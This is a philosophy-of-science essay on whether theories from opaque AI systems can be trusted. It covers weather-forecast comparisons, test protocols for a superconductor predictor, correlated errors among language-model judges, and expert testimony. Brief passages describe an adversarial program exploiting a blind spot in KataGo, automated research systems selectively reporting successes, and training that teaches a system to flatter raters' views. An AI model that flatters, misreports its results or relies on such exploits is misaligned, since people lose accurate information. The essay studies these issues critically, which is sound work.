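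Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, studied forecasts of record heat, cold and wind. In 2020, they counted 162,751 cases in which the temperature somewhere on a global grid was higher than any in the training data for that place and month, along with 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Three leading AI models were mostly more accurate than the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on the weather as a whole, but the physics-based model was more accurate than all three on the records for almost every forecast period. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their predictions had a soft upper limit.

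A newer paper, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), disputes what this shows. It points out that the AI models in Zhang's comparison were trained to minimise the average squared error, which makes the best forecast the average of what might happen. If 30 and 40 degrees are equally likely, such a model should forecast 35, even if it has learned that 40 is possible. A physics-based simulation follows one possible course of events, so it will sometimes reach 40.

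Wessel and colleagues therefore compared systems that produce many possible forecasts. In 2022, between 39 and 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the European Centre's physics-based set, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. For WeatherNext 2, an AI model, the share was 9 to 17 per cent. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based share to 9 to 16 per cent, but the AI models still scored better on measures that also counted false alarms.

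These results don't contradict the cyclone experiment. A network forecasting record heat in London could have learned from similar temperatures that Madrid often reaches, whereas Sun's team had removed strong cyclones from the whole world. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested WeatherNext 2, under its research name FGN, on cyclones. It predicted their positions better than the physics-based system for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025. It still made the strongest winds too weak, but once the team allowed for this, wind and pressure varied together much as they should. That suggests newer networks capture more of the physics than FourCastNet did. However, neither of these newer studies removed strong storms from the training data, so it remains unclear whether the newer networks could forecast a storm stronger than any in that data.

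The comparison on heat records is also awkward for realists. The European Centre's simulation is built on well-tested equations for the motion of air and heat, though it must approximate processes too small for its grid. If accuracy were a reliable guide to truth, the simulation's being less accurate than the networks would be evidence against those equations. Nobody draws that conclusion, because centuries of other experiments support the equations, and the networks have no such support.

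### What to believe about a successful model

Instrumentalists believe a theory's predictions and take no view on whether it describes anything real. Kaiser and colleagues find this attitude among scientists who accept AI models as oracles and use them to search large data sets for facts, much as a biologist uses a microscope. Instrumentalists claim less than realists do, so they have less to defend. But people want to use models on cases that nobody has checked, and instrumentalists also need a reason to expect success there. FourCastNet's record on ordinary weather was a good reason to trust its routine forecasts, but not its forecast for an unprecedented cyclone. A sensible instrumentalist believes predictions only for cases similar to those already tested, and with an opaque model it can be hard to know which cases are similar.

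In 1989 John Worrall defended structural realism, a position between instrumentalism and full realism. He noted that Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects also follow from Maxwell's theory, although the two men pictured light differently. Worrall concluded that scientists should believe in the mathematical structure of a successful theory but not in its account of what things are made of. Although this position seems to suit neural networks, which consist entirely of mathematics, Liu's networks show that predictive success does not single out one structure. Some encoded forces and others encoded ellipses, but both kinds predicted orbits. Networks that start training from different random numbers also usually end up with different parameters, even when their predictions are almost the same. A structural realist would have to find what all the successful networks have in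 common, which again requires someone to look inside them and recognise it.

Scientists can also use a model as a source of hypotheses and believe a hypothesis only once separate evidence supports it. The philosopher Eamon Duede defends this use in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022, final version 2023). He draws on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they show that an idea is correct. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, and nobody needs to understand the dream to test the idea. Duede argues that an opaque model can supply ideas in the same way, and that its opacity matters only when scientists treat its outputs as knowledge in their own right.

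In a knot theory project that DeepMind and several mathematicians published in 2021, a network learned to predict one property of a knot from others that seemed unrelated to it. The mathematicians measured which of these properties mattered most to the network's predictions and guessed a formula relating them to the predicted one. Their first guess was wrong, but they corrected it and proved the new version. The proof does not rely on the network, so nobody has to trust the network to accept the theorem.

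Duede's argument is convincing for cases like this, but scientists also use AI models in other ways. People act on a weather forecast itself, and nobody can justify it by other means before the storm arrives. Biologists often use a predicted protein structure to avoid the cost of measuring it. Even in the context of discovery, opacity is a problem if each hypothesis takes years to test, because a laboratory can pursue only a few of a model's suggestions and needs some basis for choosing them. Kaiser and colleagues propose requiring the opaque machine to write out a mathematical theory, which would solve part of this problem because scientists could then judge the theory itself.

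Emily Sullivan, the philosopher who gave the factorial example, argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that even when scientists want to learn about the world from the model itself, the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than opacity. For example, doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so a network that recognises skin cancer in photographs can help them learn more about that relation, even though they cannot follow its calculations. She contrasts it with a network that was supposed to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. That network could be just as opaque and just as accurate, but there was little independent evidence for the biological explanation its makers proposed, and it might have been responding to hairstyles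 or to how people choose to present themselves.

This explains why scientists trust the equations in a weather simulation, which separate experiments support. They doubt that they can learn anything about gravity from Vafa's network because the only link the team tested was missing. Kaiser and colleagues would apply the same idea inside a network by identifying individual steps and testing each against observation.

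But Sullivan's standard is hardest to meet when a machine's theory is most original. Doctors could connect the skin-cancer network with earlier research because they already had the concepts of a mole and a tumour. If a network relied on an alien concept, researchers would not know which phenomenon to link it to, and would have no earlier experiments on that phenomenon to consult. They could still test the network's predictions, but they would have to choose tests that a false model would probably fail.

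## How to test a theory whose reasoning nobody can follow

Scientists can test a model without understanding it, provided that its claims are about things somebody can measure. Suppose an AI system takes the recipe for any material and predicts the temperature below which the material becomes a superconductor, which carries electric current without resistance. Physicists have a good theory of superconductivity in simple metals such as lead, but they still disagree about the copper oxides, which superconduct at much higher temperatures. The system covers both kinds of material but gives no reasoning that anyone can follow.

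### Six steps for testing a superconductor theory

1. The developers put the theory's claims in observable terms. For each material they state a recipe, a crystal structure and a critical temperature with a margin of error, such as 60 kelvins plus or minus 10. All parties agree that a sample superconducts only if its resistance vanishes and it also expels magnetic fields. They also agree how pure a sample must be for the test to count.
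2. The developers seal the predictions. They freeze the model, run it on 10,000 materials that nobody has made, and deposit every answer with a third party, including the answers for materials that should not superconduct.
3. Sceptics choose the tests. They build a cheap rival that gives each new material the critical temperature of the most similar known one. They then pick 30 materials that should superconduct according to the system but not according to the rival.
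4. Three independent laboratories make and measure each material. They buy their ingredients separately and do not know the predictions.
5. The laboratories test the system outside its training domain, on families of materials missing from its data and at much higher pressures.
6. Someone other than the developers publishes every result, sorted by type of material, so that users can see where the theory fails.

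Sealing predictions stops developers from reporting only the successes afterwards. If 3 per cent of candidate materials superconduct, a system that names 1,000 at random will be right about 30 times, and a report on those 30 alone would look impressive. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, cites an evaluation of two automated research systems that found this kind of selection, as well as overlap between training and test data. The evaluators needed the logs and code to detect these problems, which readers of the finished papers could easily have missed. Biologists have used a form of sealing since 1994 in a contest called CASP, where programs predict protein structures that laboratories have not yet published. AlphaFold 2 established its reputation there in 2020.

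The sceptics look for materials on which the system's predictions differ from the rival's because, as Bayes' rule implies, a correct prediction counts for more when a false theory would probably have missed it. If 21 of their 30 materials superconduct, when luck would have produced about one, the system has learned something the rival lacks. But the sceptics chose hard cases, so their results don't show how often the system is right in general. To measure that, the laboratories also need to test materials drawn at random.

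LK-99 shows why laboratories should prepare their own samples. In 2023, a South Korean team reported that this compound superconducts at room temperature. Other laboratories traced a sharp drop in its resistance to copper sulphide, an impurity in the samples, and found that pure crystals were insulators. Measuring only the original samples again would have shown the same drop.

Developers can also test the system on past discoveries. Until 1986, no known material superconducted above about 23 kelvins. That year Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a copper oxide that did so at about 30, and within a year other researchers had reached 93. The developers could retrain the system on data from before 1986 and see whether it predicts these materials. Success would be evidence about the training method, since the retrained model would have different parameters from the one people want to use. If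 the system is also trained on scientific papers, the developers would have to remove every text that mentions the discovery.

The published record might look like this, with invented results for random samples of each type:

| Type of material | Tested | Critical temperature within the stated margin |
|---|---|---|
| Metal alloys | 40 | 38 |
| Copper oxides | 40 | 31 |
| Families missing from the training data | 40 | 12 |
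| Any material at very high pressure | 20 | 1 |

Engineers could reasonably use this theory for alloys, and chemists could use it to decide which copper oxides to try first. Nobody should use it at high pressure. The combined score of 82 out of 140 would not show these differences. If the developers then retrained the model on the materials it got wrong, those materials could no longer serve as a test, and they would need new sealed predictions for the new version.

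### Consilience and robustness

All these tests measure critical temperatures, so a theory could pass them and still be wrong about other aspects of superconductivity. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell thought a theory deserved more confidence when it also explained facts of a different kind from those it was built on, which he called consilience. His main example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell*, was Newton's theory of gravity. The motions of Jupiter's moons and those of the planets each led Newton to infer a force that weakens with the square of the distance. The same force also accounted for falling bodies, and he extended the theory to the tides without adding any new assumptions.

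A theory has what Whewell called consilience when it explains kinds of facts it wasn't devised to explain. Consilience correctly showed that Newton's law of gravity covers moons, planets and tides to a very good approximation. Whewell's claim that such cases convince people that a theory's truth "is certain" was too strong, since Newton's law later turned out not to be exactly true.

The superconductor theory would gain support in the same way if it also predicted how strong a magnetic field each material can withstand and how much heat the material absorbs near its critical temperature. But a network trained on both temperatures and magnetic fields might have learned two unconnected rules, in which case success with one would not support the other. The developers could check this much as Vafa's team checked for gravity, by training the network on temperatures alone and seeing how few examples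 it needs to learn about magnetic fields.

Philosophers now call a related idea robustness. In the 1960s, the ecologist Richard Levins proposed that scientists study one problem with several models, each with different simplifications. If the models agree, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". In 1981, William Wimsatt added that this works only if the models are at least partly independent. He warned of "illusory robustness" when people wrongly assume that they are.

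Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, use Thomas Schelling's model of segregation to illustrate the problem. Two groups live on a checkerboard, and people move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even if everyone is content with a third of their neighbours being like them, the board ends up divided into separate areas. A researcher could vary how far people look around them and get the same result every time. This would show something about real cities only if there were reason to think one of these versions describes them correctly. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to Levins that models may agree because of something they have in common rather than because of how the world is.

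Defenders of robustness reply that the practice can at least show that a result doesn't depend on one particular false assumption. This is right, but the value of agreement then depends on what the researchers varied. As Houkes and colleagues put it, "there is no strength in numbers here per se". Suppose five copies of the superconductor network, trained from different random starting numbers, all predict that a certain material superconducts. Their agreement shows that the prediction is not an accident of the starting numbers, but all five could have learned the same mistake from the same database. Agreement from a simulation built on the equations for electrons would add more, because its errors would probably have other causes.

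### The effective number of independent sources

A formula from survey statistics expresses how much agreement is worth. Ten interviews in one village tell a pollster less about a country than ten interviews in different places, because neighbours resemble one another. *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (1975) gives the calculation behind it. Suppose *n* sources make errors of the same typical size, and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The variance of the sum of the errors, which measures how widely it scatters, is then 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times what it would be with unrelated errors. The sources therefore reduce error only as much as a smaller number of independent ones would:

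effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

For ten models with an error correlation of 0.6, this gives 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more such models hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.67 here. Two laboratory measurements with unrelated errors count as two, so if each were as accurate as one model, they would provide more evidence than a million of these models.

The formula uses the correlation between the sources' errors, so sources that agree because they are all correct do not lose any weight. But researchers can measure this correlation only on questions with known answers. A theory in a new framework may have no such questions, and the correlation could be higher for that theory than on familiar questions.

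### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

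These comparisons probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and two models that both correctly answer a question with a wrong key would be counted as sharing an error. This affects accurate models most, because mistaken keys account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

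Several studies have since applied the formula to panels of language-model judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested five small models, with two prompts each, and three leading models from different companies on choosing the better of two answers.

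| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, small models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three leading models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, so mistaken labels could explain a good part of their shared errors. Hossain and colleagues checked the effect of wrong labels, but they give figures only for the small models, which make many more errors of their own. The researchers do not claim to know why the leading models share so many errors.

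They also found that mixing strong and weak models made a panel more independent. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the three leading models alone reached a correct majority verdict 93.3 per cent of the time, against 91.5 per cent for the mixed panel of eleven. A more independent panel can still be less accurate if its judges are worse, because the effective number measures only how much evidence a panel loses through shared errors.

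None of these studies tested scientific theories, but they give a reason to be careful if three companies' AI systems all endorse a new superconductor. Unless someone has shown that the systems' errors in this field are unrelated, it is safer to count the three endorsements as little more than one.

### Two readings of convergence

AI systems also resemble one another internally. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reported that as vision and language models grow, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar. For example, if a vision model represents photographs of a harbour and a beach as similar, a large language model will tend to represent their captions as similar too. Huh and colleagues suggest that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms.

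If that is right, agreement between models is evidence about the world, and it would also support the natural abstraction hypothesis. But the models may instead agree because they learned from mostly the same texts and pictures with similar methods, as two maps may match because both were copied from a third.

Researchers first have to establish how much models' representations converge. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that larger models can score as more similar just because of their size. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), correcting for chance similarity removed most of the growth in scores that compare the overall arrangement of the data. The models still increasingly agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies that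 the correction itself can make the overall trend disappear, so the question "remains open". *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that researchers disagree about what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent agreement may reflect spurious correlations.

Both readings are probably partly true. Learning from reality alone can't easily explain shared errors, at least where the answer key is correct. But photographs and captions are different kinds of data, so identical inputs can't explain a match between them. The match could still come from human habits, because people choose both what to photograph and what to write about it. Similarly, databases of superconductors mostly contain materials that chemists could make and thought worth publishing, so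 two networks of different design might agree because both learned which materials chemists like to study.

Researchers could test whether models agree on a theory only because their training data share a source. If one model learned only from laboratory measurements and another only from simulations based on physical equations, their agreement would be harder to explain that way. Researchers could also plant the same false pattern in two training sets and see whether the models converge on it as readily as on true ones.

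### What the tests cannot settle

Even if a theory passes every well-chosen test, those tests cover only a sample of the cases it applies to. Suppose the laboratories draw 60 alloys at random and the theory is right about all of them. A theory that fails for one alloy in twenty would still pass 60 such tests in a row about 5 per cent of the time. This calculation applies only to alloys like those in the sample, so it sets no limit on the error rate for more unusual alloys that engineers might use later.

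When people understand a theory, they can often say in advance where it will fail. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. A chemist who knows this expects errors at high pressure, where the molecules are crowded together, before testing any gas. Users of the superconductor system have no stated assumptions from which to predict its errors. The system's confidence in its predictions may not help either. Mo notes that even AlphaFold's high-confidence predictions contain errors that its confidence scores do not reveal.

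Some claims are also too expensive, dangerous or slow to test. A laboratory can measure a critical temperature in a day once it has a sample, but directly checking the system's prediction that a cable will last 40 years takes 40 years. Engineers could age the cable faster by heating it, but they would then rely on another theory about how heat speeds up ageing. Nobody should make a more contagious virus to test a theory of how viruses become more contagious. AlphaFold has predicted about 200 million protein structures, far more than biologists could ever measure.

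When a prediction fails, it may be unclear what went wrong. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because scientists also rely on assumptions about their instruments and materials. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's law and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets. They found Neptune in 1846. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier later tried to explain Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, but in that case Newton's law was wrong.

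If a material fails to superconduct as predicted, the theory's defenders can blame the sample, and they may be right. Yttrium barium copper oxide, for example, superconducts at about 90 kelvins, but not at all if it has lost one oxygen atom in seven. Agreeing on purity checks before the tests rules out only the excuses that people have thought of. If the model is at fault, physicists can only record the failure and see whether similar materials fail too.

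### The proposal to accept "safe alienness"

A proposal called "safe alienness" would set a rule for accepting results that nobody fully understands. A result qualifies if it is unlike anything people have produced, is hard to translate step by step into human reasoning, and passes external validation. The validation can come from reproducible experiments, confirmation by other models, or agreement with established theories.

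A result can deserve trust without anyone understanding it, as the proposal says, but only the validation gives a reason for trust. The other conditions explain why a result is alien, and a result that is far from existing knowledge should need more testing. The proposal also treats very different checks as equal. Three laboratories with separate samples can add a great deal of evidence, but three models that share most of their errors may add little more than one. Agreement with established theories is a poor test of the results that would change science most, and Copernicus's astronomy would have failed it.

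The proposal's examples show how much depends on the type of check. DeepMind's AlphaTensor found faster ways to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers, and anyone can confirm by algebra that these work in every case. AlphaFold 3's predictions of how proteins and other molecules fit together have no such guarantee. Mo cites a 2025 analysis of 74 structures from a family of receptors that many drugs act on. AlphaFold 3 captured the receptors' overall shape but often misplaced the molecules that bind to them, which is the part a drug designer needs.

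Whether a result is "safe" also depends on what people intend to do with it. Chemists who use the superconductor theory to decide which alloys to make next lose a few weeks if a prediction is wrong. But if a hospital buys a scanner whose magnet depends on an untested alloy, a wrong prediction could injure a patient. The theory's 38 successes out of 40 could therefore justify the chemists' decision but not the hospital's.

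## Whether an AI system can be trusted as a scientific expert

The chemists and the hospital in the superconductor example would have test results to rely on. Most people who accept a scientific claim have never seen such results and accept it because an expert told them. Philosophers have tried to work out the conditions under which this is rational. If an AI system could meet those conditions, scientists might accept its theory much as a patient accepts a diagnosis.

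### Believing what one cannot check

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He argues that his belief about smoking is rational because he has good reasons to believe that medical researchers have the evidence. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means relying on another's knowledge because one cannot check the evidence oneself. Hardwig thought people who refused to depend on anyone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, because life is too short to investigate everything.

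Scientists depend on one another too. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper from 1983 with 99 authors. The project took about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 to collect the data. The physicists searched more than two million pictures and found 47 events involving charmed particles. No author could have done all this alone, and many would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig suggests that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows it.

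In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi accepts this dependence but rejects Hardwig's claim that the layperson has no evidence. Almassi seems right, because a reliable expert's word makes a claim more probable and is therefore evidence for it.

Hardwig also held that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence, which is a problem for AI. If nobody can follow an AI system's reasoning, the chain for a new prediction ends at the machine. Even if physicists have tested the system on other predictions, they have evidence about the system but none about the new prediction.

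He thought bias and bad faith mattered less among experts than between an expert and a layperson, because experts can test one another's arguments and find the bad ones. When nobody can follow a theory, every scientist is in the position of a layperson, and no human could find a fault in its reasoning.

### Arguments, agreement, credentials and interests

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Laypeople are unlikely to succeed by studying the disputed question themselves because, as *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out, experts have much more training. Goldman therefore listed five kinds of evidence about the experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise, their interests and their track records.

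Goldman had human experts in mind. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell proposes treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers, purely as a model. Philosophers can then ask Goldman's questions about an AI system without assuming that it has beliefs or intentions.

A layperson can use an argument directly, by checking its premises and whether they support the conclusion, but only if the argument can be followed. Goldman also described an indirect use. If only one of two experts can answer every objection, that expert probably knows more, even if the audience cannot judge the answers. He was warier of treating quick, smooth replies as a sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters can produce them without knowing much. A language model replies quickly and smoothly whether it is right or wrong, so its manner is no evidence that it is right. Its answers to objections are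 worth more if critics ask about things they can measure, such as why a certain alloy failed to superconduct and what change would fix it, although the evidence then comes from the measurement rather than the argument.

Agreement from a second expert helps only if that expert is less likely to agree when the first is wrong. Goldman showed this with Bayes' rule. Suppose an AI system endorses true hypotheses with probability 0.9 and false ones with probability 0.1, so that its endorsement multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by 9. The effect of a second endorsement depends on how often the second system agrees with the first:

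| Second system agrees when the first is right | Second system agrees when the first is wrong | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.72/0.08 = 9 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.72/0.02 = 36 |

If a second AI system endorses whatever the first one does, its endorsement adds no evidence. Goldman gives the example of a guru's followers, who believe whatever the guru believes and are exactly as reliable. Agreement between systems that err independently can still support a theory humans cannot understand, because people can measure agreement without following the reasoning. But current AI systems share many of their errors, so someone would first have to show that the two systems in question do not.

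Credentials are less useful for judging an AI system. Goldman observed that they are also a form of agreement, because examiners certify candidates who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners consider fundamental. An AI system that worked in its own framework could not earn such a credential, because the examiners would not recognise its methods. Experts can still certify that the developers tested the system properly, for example by sealing its predictions in advance, but this does not certify the theory itself.

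Goldman also allowed people to infer that an expert's students have similar expertise. Users should be slower to infer that a new version of a model has the expertise of the previous one, because retraining can remove abilities.

Goldman illustrated the effect of interests with a study of research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI system has no salary or career to protect, but the company that sells it has a financial interest in its success. Training can also introduce unintended bias. If the people who rated a system's answers during training preferred answers that confirmed their own views, the system may have learned to give such answers. Outsiders do not need to understand a system's theory to find out who paid for the system and how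 its makers trained it. This information can give them reasons for doubt, but an unbiased system could still be wrong.

### What a track record supports

Goldman thought that track records might be a layperson's best evidence of expertise. His example is the claim that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an expert can assess this now, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day can check it. People who see an astronomer get many such claims right can infer that the astronomer has special knowledge, without acquiring it themselves. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine out of thousands.

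This reasoning does not require anyone to follow the expert's thinking, so it applies to AI systems as well. But success on questions that people have checked is a reason to trust answers to unchecked questions only if the two kinds of questions are alike in the ways that affect the answer.

| What people have checked | What nobody has checked | Does the record carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Many past eclipses | An eclipse in 2130 | Yes, because the same motions produce both |
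| The critical temperatures of 40 alloys drawn at random | Another alloy drawn from the same group | Yes, with a similar risk of error |
| How a cable ages in one year | How it ages in 40 years | Only if no new kind of damage begins later |
| Which drugs lower blood glucose | How those drugs work | Hardly, because a system can predict an effect without knowing its cause |

Someone has to know enough about the subject to judge which differences between cases matter. Astronomers can do this for eclipses because they understand gravity. When a theory is opaque, scientists have to rely on their existing knowledge, which is least reliable where the machine's theory departs from it.

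Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that a track record alone cannot justify believing that a deep learning model is reliable. The record of deep learning in general is of little use because nobody knows how many attempts to train a model have failed. A particular model's record is more informative, but two models with equally good test scores can behave very differently in use. Duede also points out that unusual cases can be common as a group. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of unusual case, each with a probability of one in a million. Together they would make up a tenth of all cases, but a test on 10,000 random cases would include only about 1,000 unusual ones, covering at most about 1 per cent of the kinds.

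Such a test would still give a good estimate of how often the model errs on average, if future cases come from the same source. So Duede's conclusion seems too strong for routine use on familiar cases. It is more convincing for new theories, because scientists want them mainly for cases nobody has tried.

Developers can correct a system during training only when they have something to check its answers against. A system may therefore have become good at the kinds of question that people can check, but received no comparable correction on the rest.

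Scientists could group questions by how long their answers take to check, then see whether a system's accuracy falls as that time increases. If 95 per cent of its answers were correct when checking took a day, but only 70 per cent when it took a year, they should expect it to do worse still when checking takes 40 years. If its accuracy stayed level, that would be modest support for trusting it on answers that take longer to check.

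Heavy use of an AI system does not add to its track record either, because many laboratories could use the same prediction before anyone tested it. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, notes that researchers take most of AlphaFold's predictions at face value for further modelling, for example in drug discovery, where experiments come much later.

### Why chess players trust an engine

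Chess players accept moves they cannot explain because the engine that chose them keeps winning. Chess ratings turn such a record into a forecast. If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A chess player with a 400-point Elo lead has an expected score of about 0.91 per game, or ten points for every one the opponent scores. The best chess engines lead the best human players by more than 400 Elo points.

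Several features of chess make this record a good reason to trust engines. Every game ends within hours in a result nobody disputes, and engines have played enormous numbers of games. The rules stay the same, so new games pose the same kind of problem as past ones. Opponents look for an engine's weaknesses and win when they find one.

A scientific theory has few of these advantages. Testing it may take decades, and scientists may disagree about what a result means. No rule guarantees that a new family of materials will behave like the old ones. Sceptics have to search for the theory's weak points themselves, guessing where to look.

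An AI system can have an excellent record and still have a serious weakness, even in a game with fixed rules. KataGo, a program for the board game Go, plays far better than any person. In 2022, researchers trained another program to beat it and found that KataGo often failed to respond when an opponent was surrounding a large ring of its stones. The American amateur Kellin Pelrine learned to exploit this weakness and won 14 of 15 games in 2023. Strong players had not found it because such positions hardly ever arise in ordinary games. A scientific theory could similarly fail under conditions that ordinary experiments never test.

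### Trust, reliance and accountability

In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen (2023) argues that AI undermines the trust that science depends on. She draws on the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between trust and mere reliance. A climber relies on her rope and may be let down if it snaps, but she is betrayed only if someone she trusted, such as a friend who promised to inspect the rope, didn't bother to do it.

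According to Koskinen, philosophers widely agree that scientists have to trust one another, not merely rely on one another. Scientists cannot check all their colleagues' work, so they need to believe that their colleagues are honest and careful. In 1991, Hardwig called this trustworthiness "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". When scientists use instruments they do not understand, they trust the people who built them, as someone crossing a bridge trusts its engineers.

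Even the developers of a deep neural network cannot fully grasp how it reaches its results. Koskinen concludes that no accountable person can take full responsibility for those results, and that existing accounts of trust in science therefore fail for AI. This lack of responsibility is most obvious when a result depends on a value judgement. A pathologist who classifies doubtful tissue samples as cancerous to avoid missing a tumour can defend that choice, whereas a network's classifications may reflect a different balance between missed tumours and false alarms, which nobody chose.

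Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had offered a different account in 2018, which they called computational reliabilism. In their view, scientists may believe the results of an opaque simulation if they can show that it consistently produces reliable ones. Koskinen lists the four sources of evidence they name:

- verification and validation, which establish that the program does the intended calculation and that its results fit the world;
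- robustness analysis;
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- expert knowledge.

Durán has since extended the account to machine learning, adding indicators such as performance measures and the research culture in which people build and maintain a system. The account treats an AI system as an instrument. Koskinen accepts that it describes scientific practice well but objects that it ignores responsibility. The account is also less useful for a machine-made theory than for a weather simulation. Meteorologists can verify that a simulation correctly solves equations that other experiments support. If nobody can follow a theory, there may be no equations to compare the program with, and experts may have little relevant knowledge, which leaves mostly validation and the track record as grounds for trust.

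Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies to Koskinen that scientists need an opaque system to be reliable but do not need to trust it. They do need to trust the researchers who evaluated it. His example is AlphaFold 2, whose reliability researchers established by experiment without understanding the network. This is a good answer for proteins like those in the tests, because the evaluators are accountable and would lose their reputations if they faked the results. But they can vouch only for what they tested. If the system proposes a theory about something else, no accountable person can vouch for it, which is the problem Koskinen raised.

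Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, suggests that scientists may be asking too much if they demand full transparency before trusting an AI system. He also argues that developers can be responsible for a system whose processing they cannot follow. The law holds people responsible for things they do not understand. For example, a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite without knowing why the dog bit. Such responsibility gives developers a reason to test their systems thoroughly, but it does not by itself make any particular prediction more likely to be true.

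Duede thinks that AI systems fit neither of the usual categories of trusted sources, instruments and experts. Scientists trust a mercury thermometer because it exploits a regular physical process, and a simulation because it carries out a procedure based on theory. They believe experts without checking every claim because they can presume that experts reason honestly and follow good practice. Duede argues that none of these reasons applies to deep learning, because scientists stand in a different relation to the process that produces its outputs. He allows that they may be justified in relying on it, but thinks philosophers need a new account of why.

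Rico Hauswald's *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) argues for the bolder view that AI systems can be epistemic authorities, sources to which people have good reason to defer, even though authorities are usually understood as people who pass on beliefs through testimony. Whether an AI system is an authority or an instrument matters when a scientist disagrees with it. A physicist who gets a strange reading from a thermometer uses her own judgement to decide whether it is broken. Hardwig says that a layperson who objects to an expert's view has to let the expert decide whether the objection is good. If an AI system had the same authority, the physicist would have to give up objections that still seemed sound to her. That could be reasonable on questions where the system has repeatedly been right and physicists wrong. On other questions it would be reckless, since no other human expert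 could overrule the system.

### Whether human reasoning is opaque too

Nobody can read a scientist's reasoning from her brain either, and people are often mistaken about their own reasons. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. The shoppers said they chose by quality, and nobody mentioned position. If people trust human experts despite such mistakes, it may seem unfair to demand more of machines.

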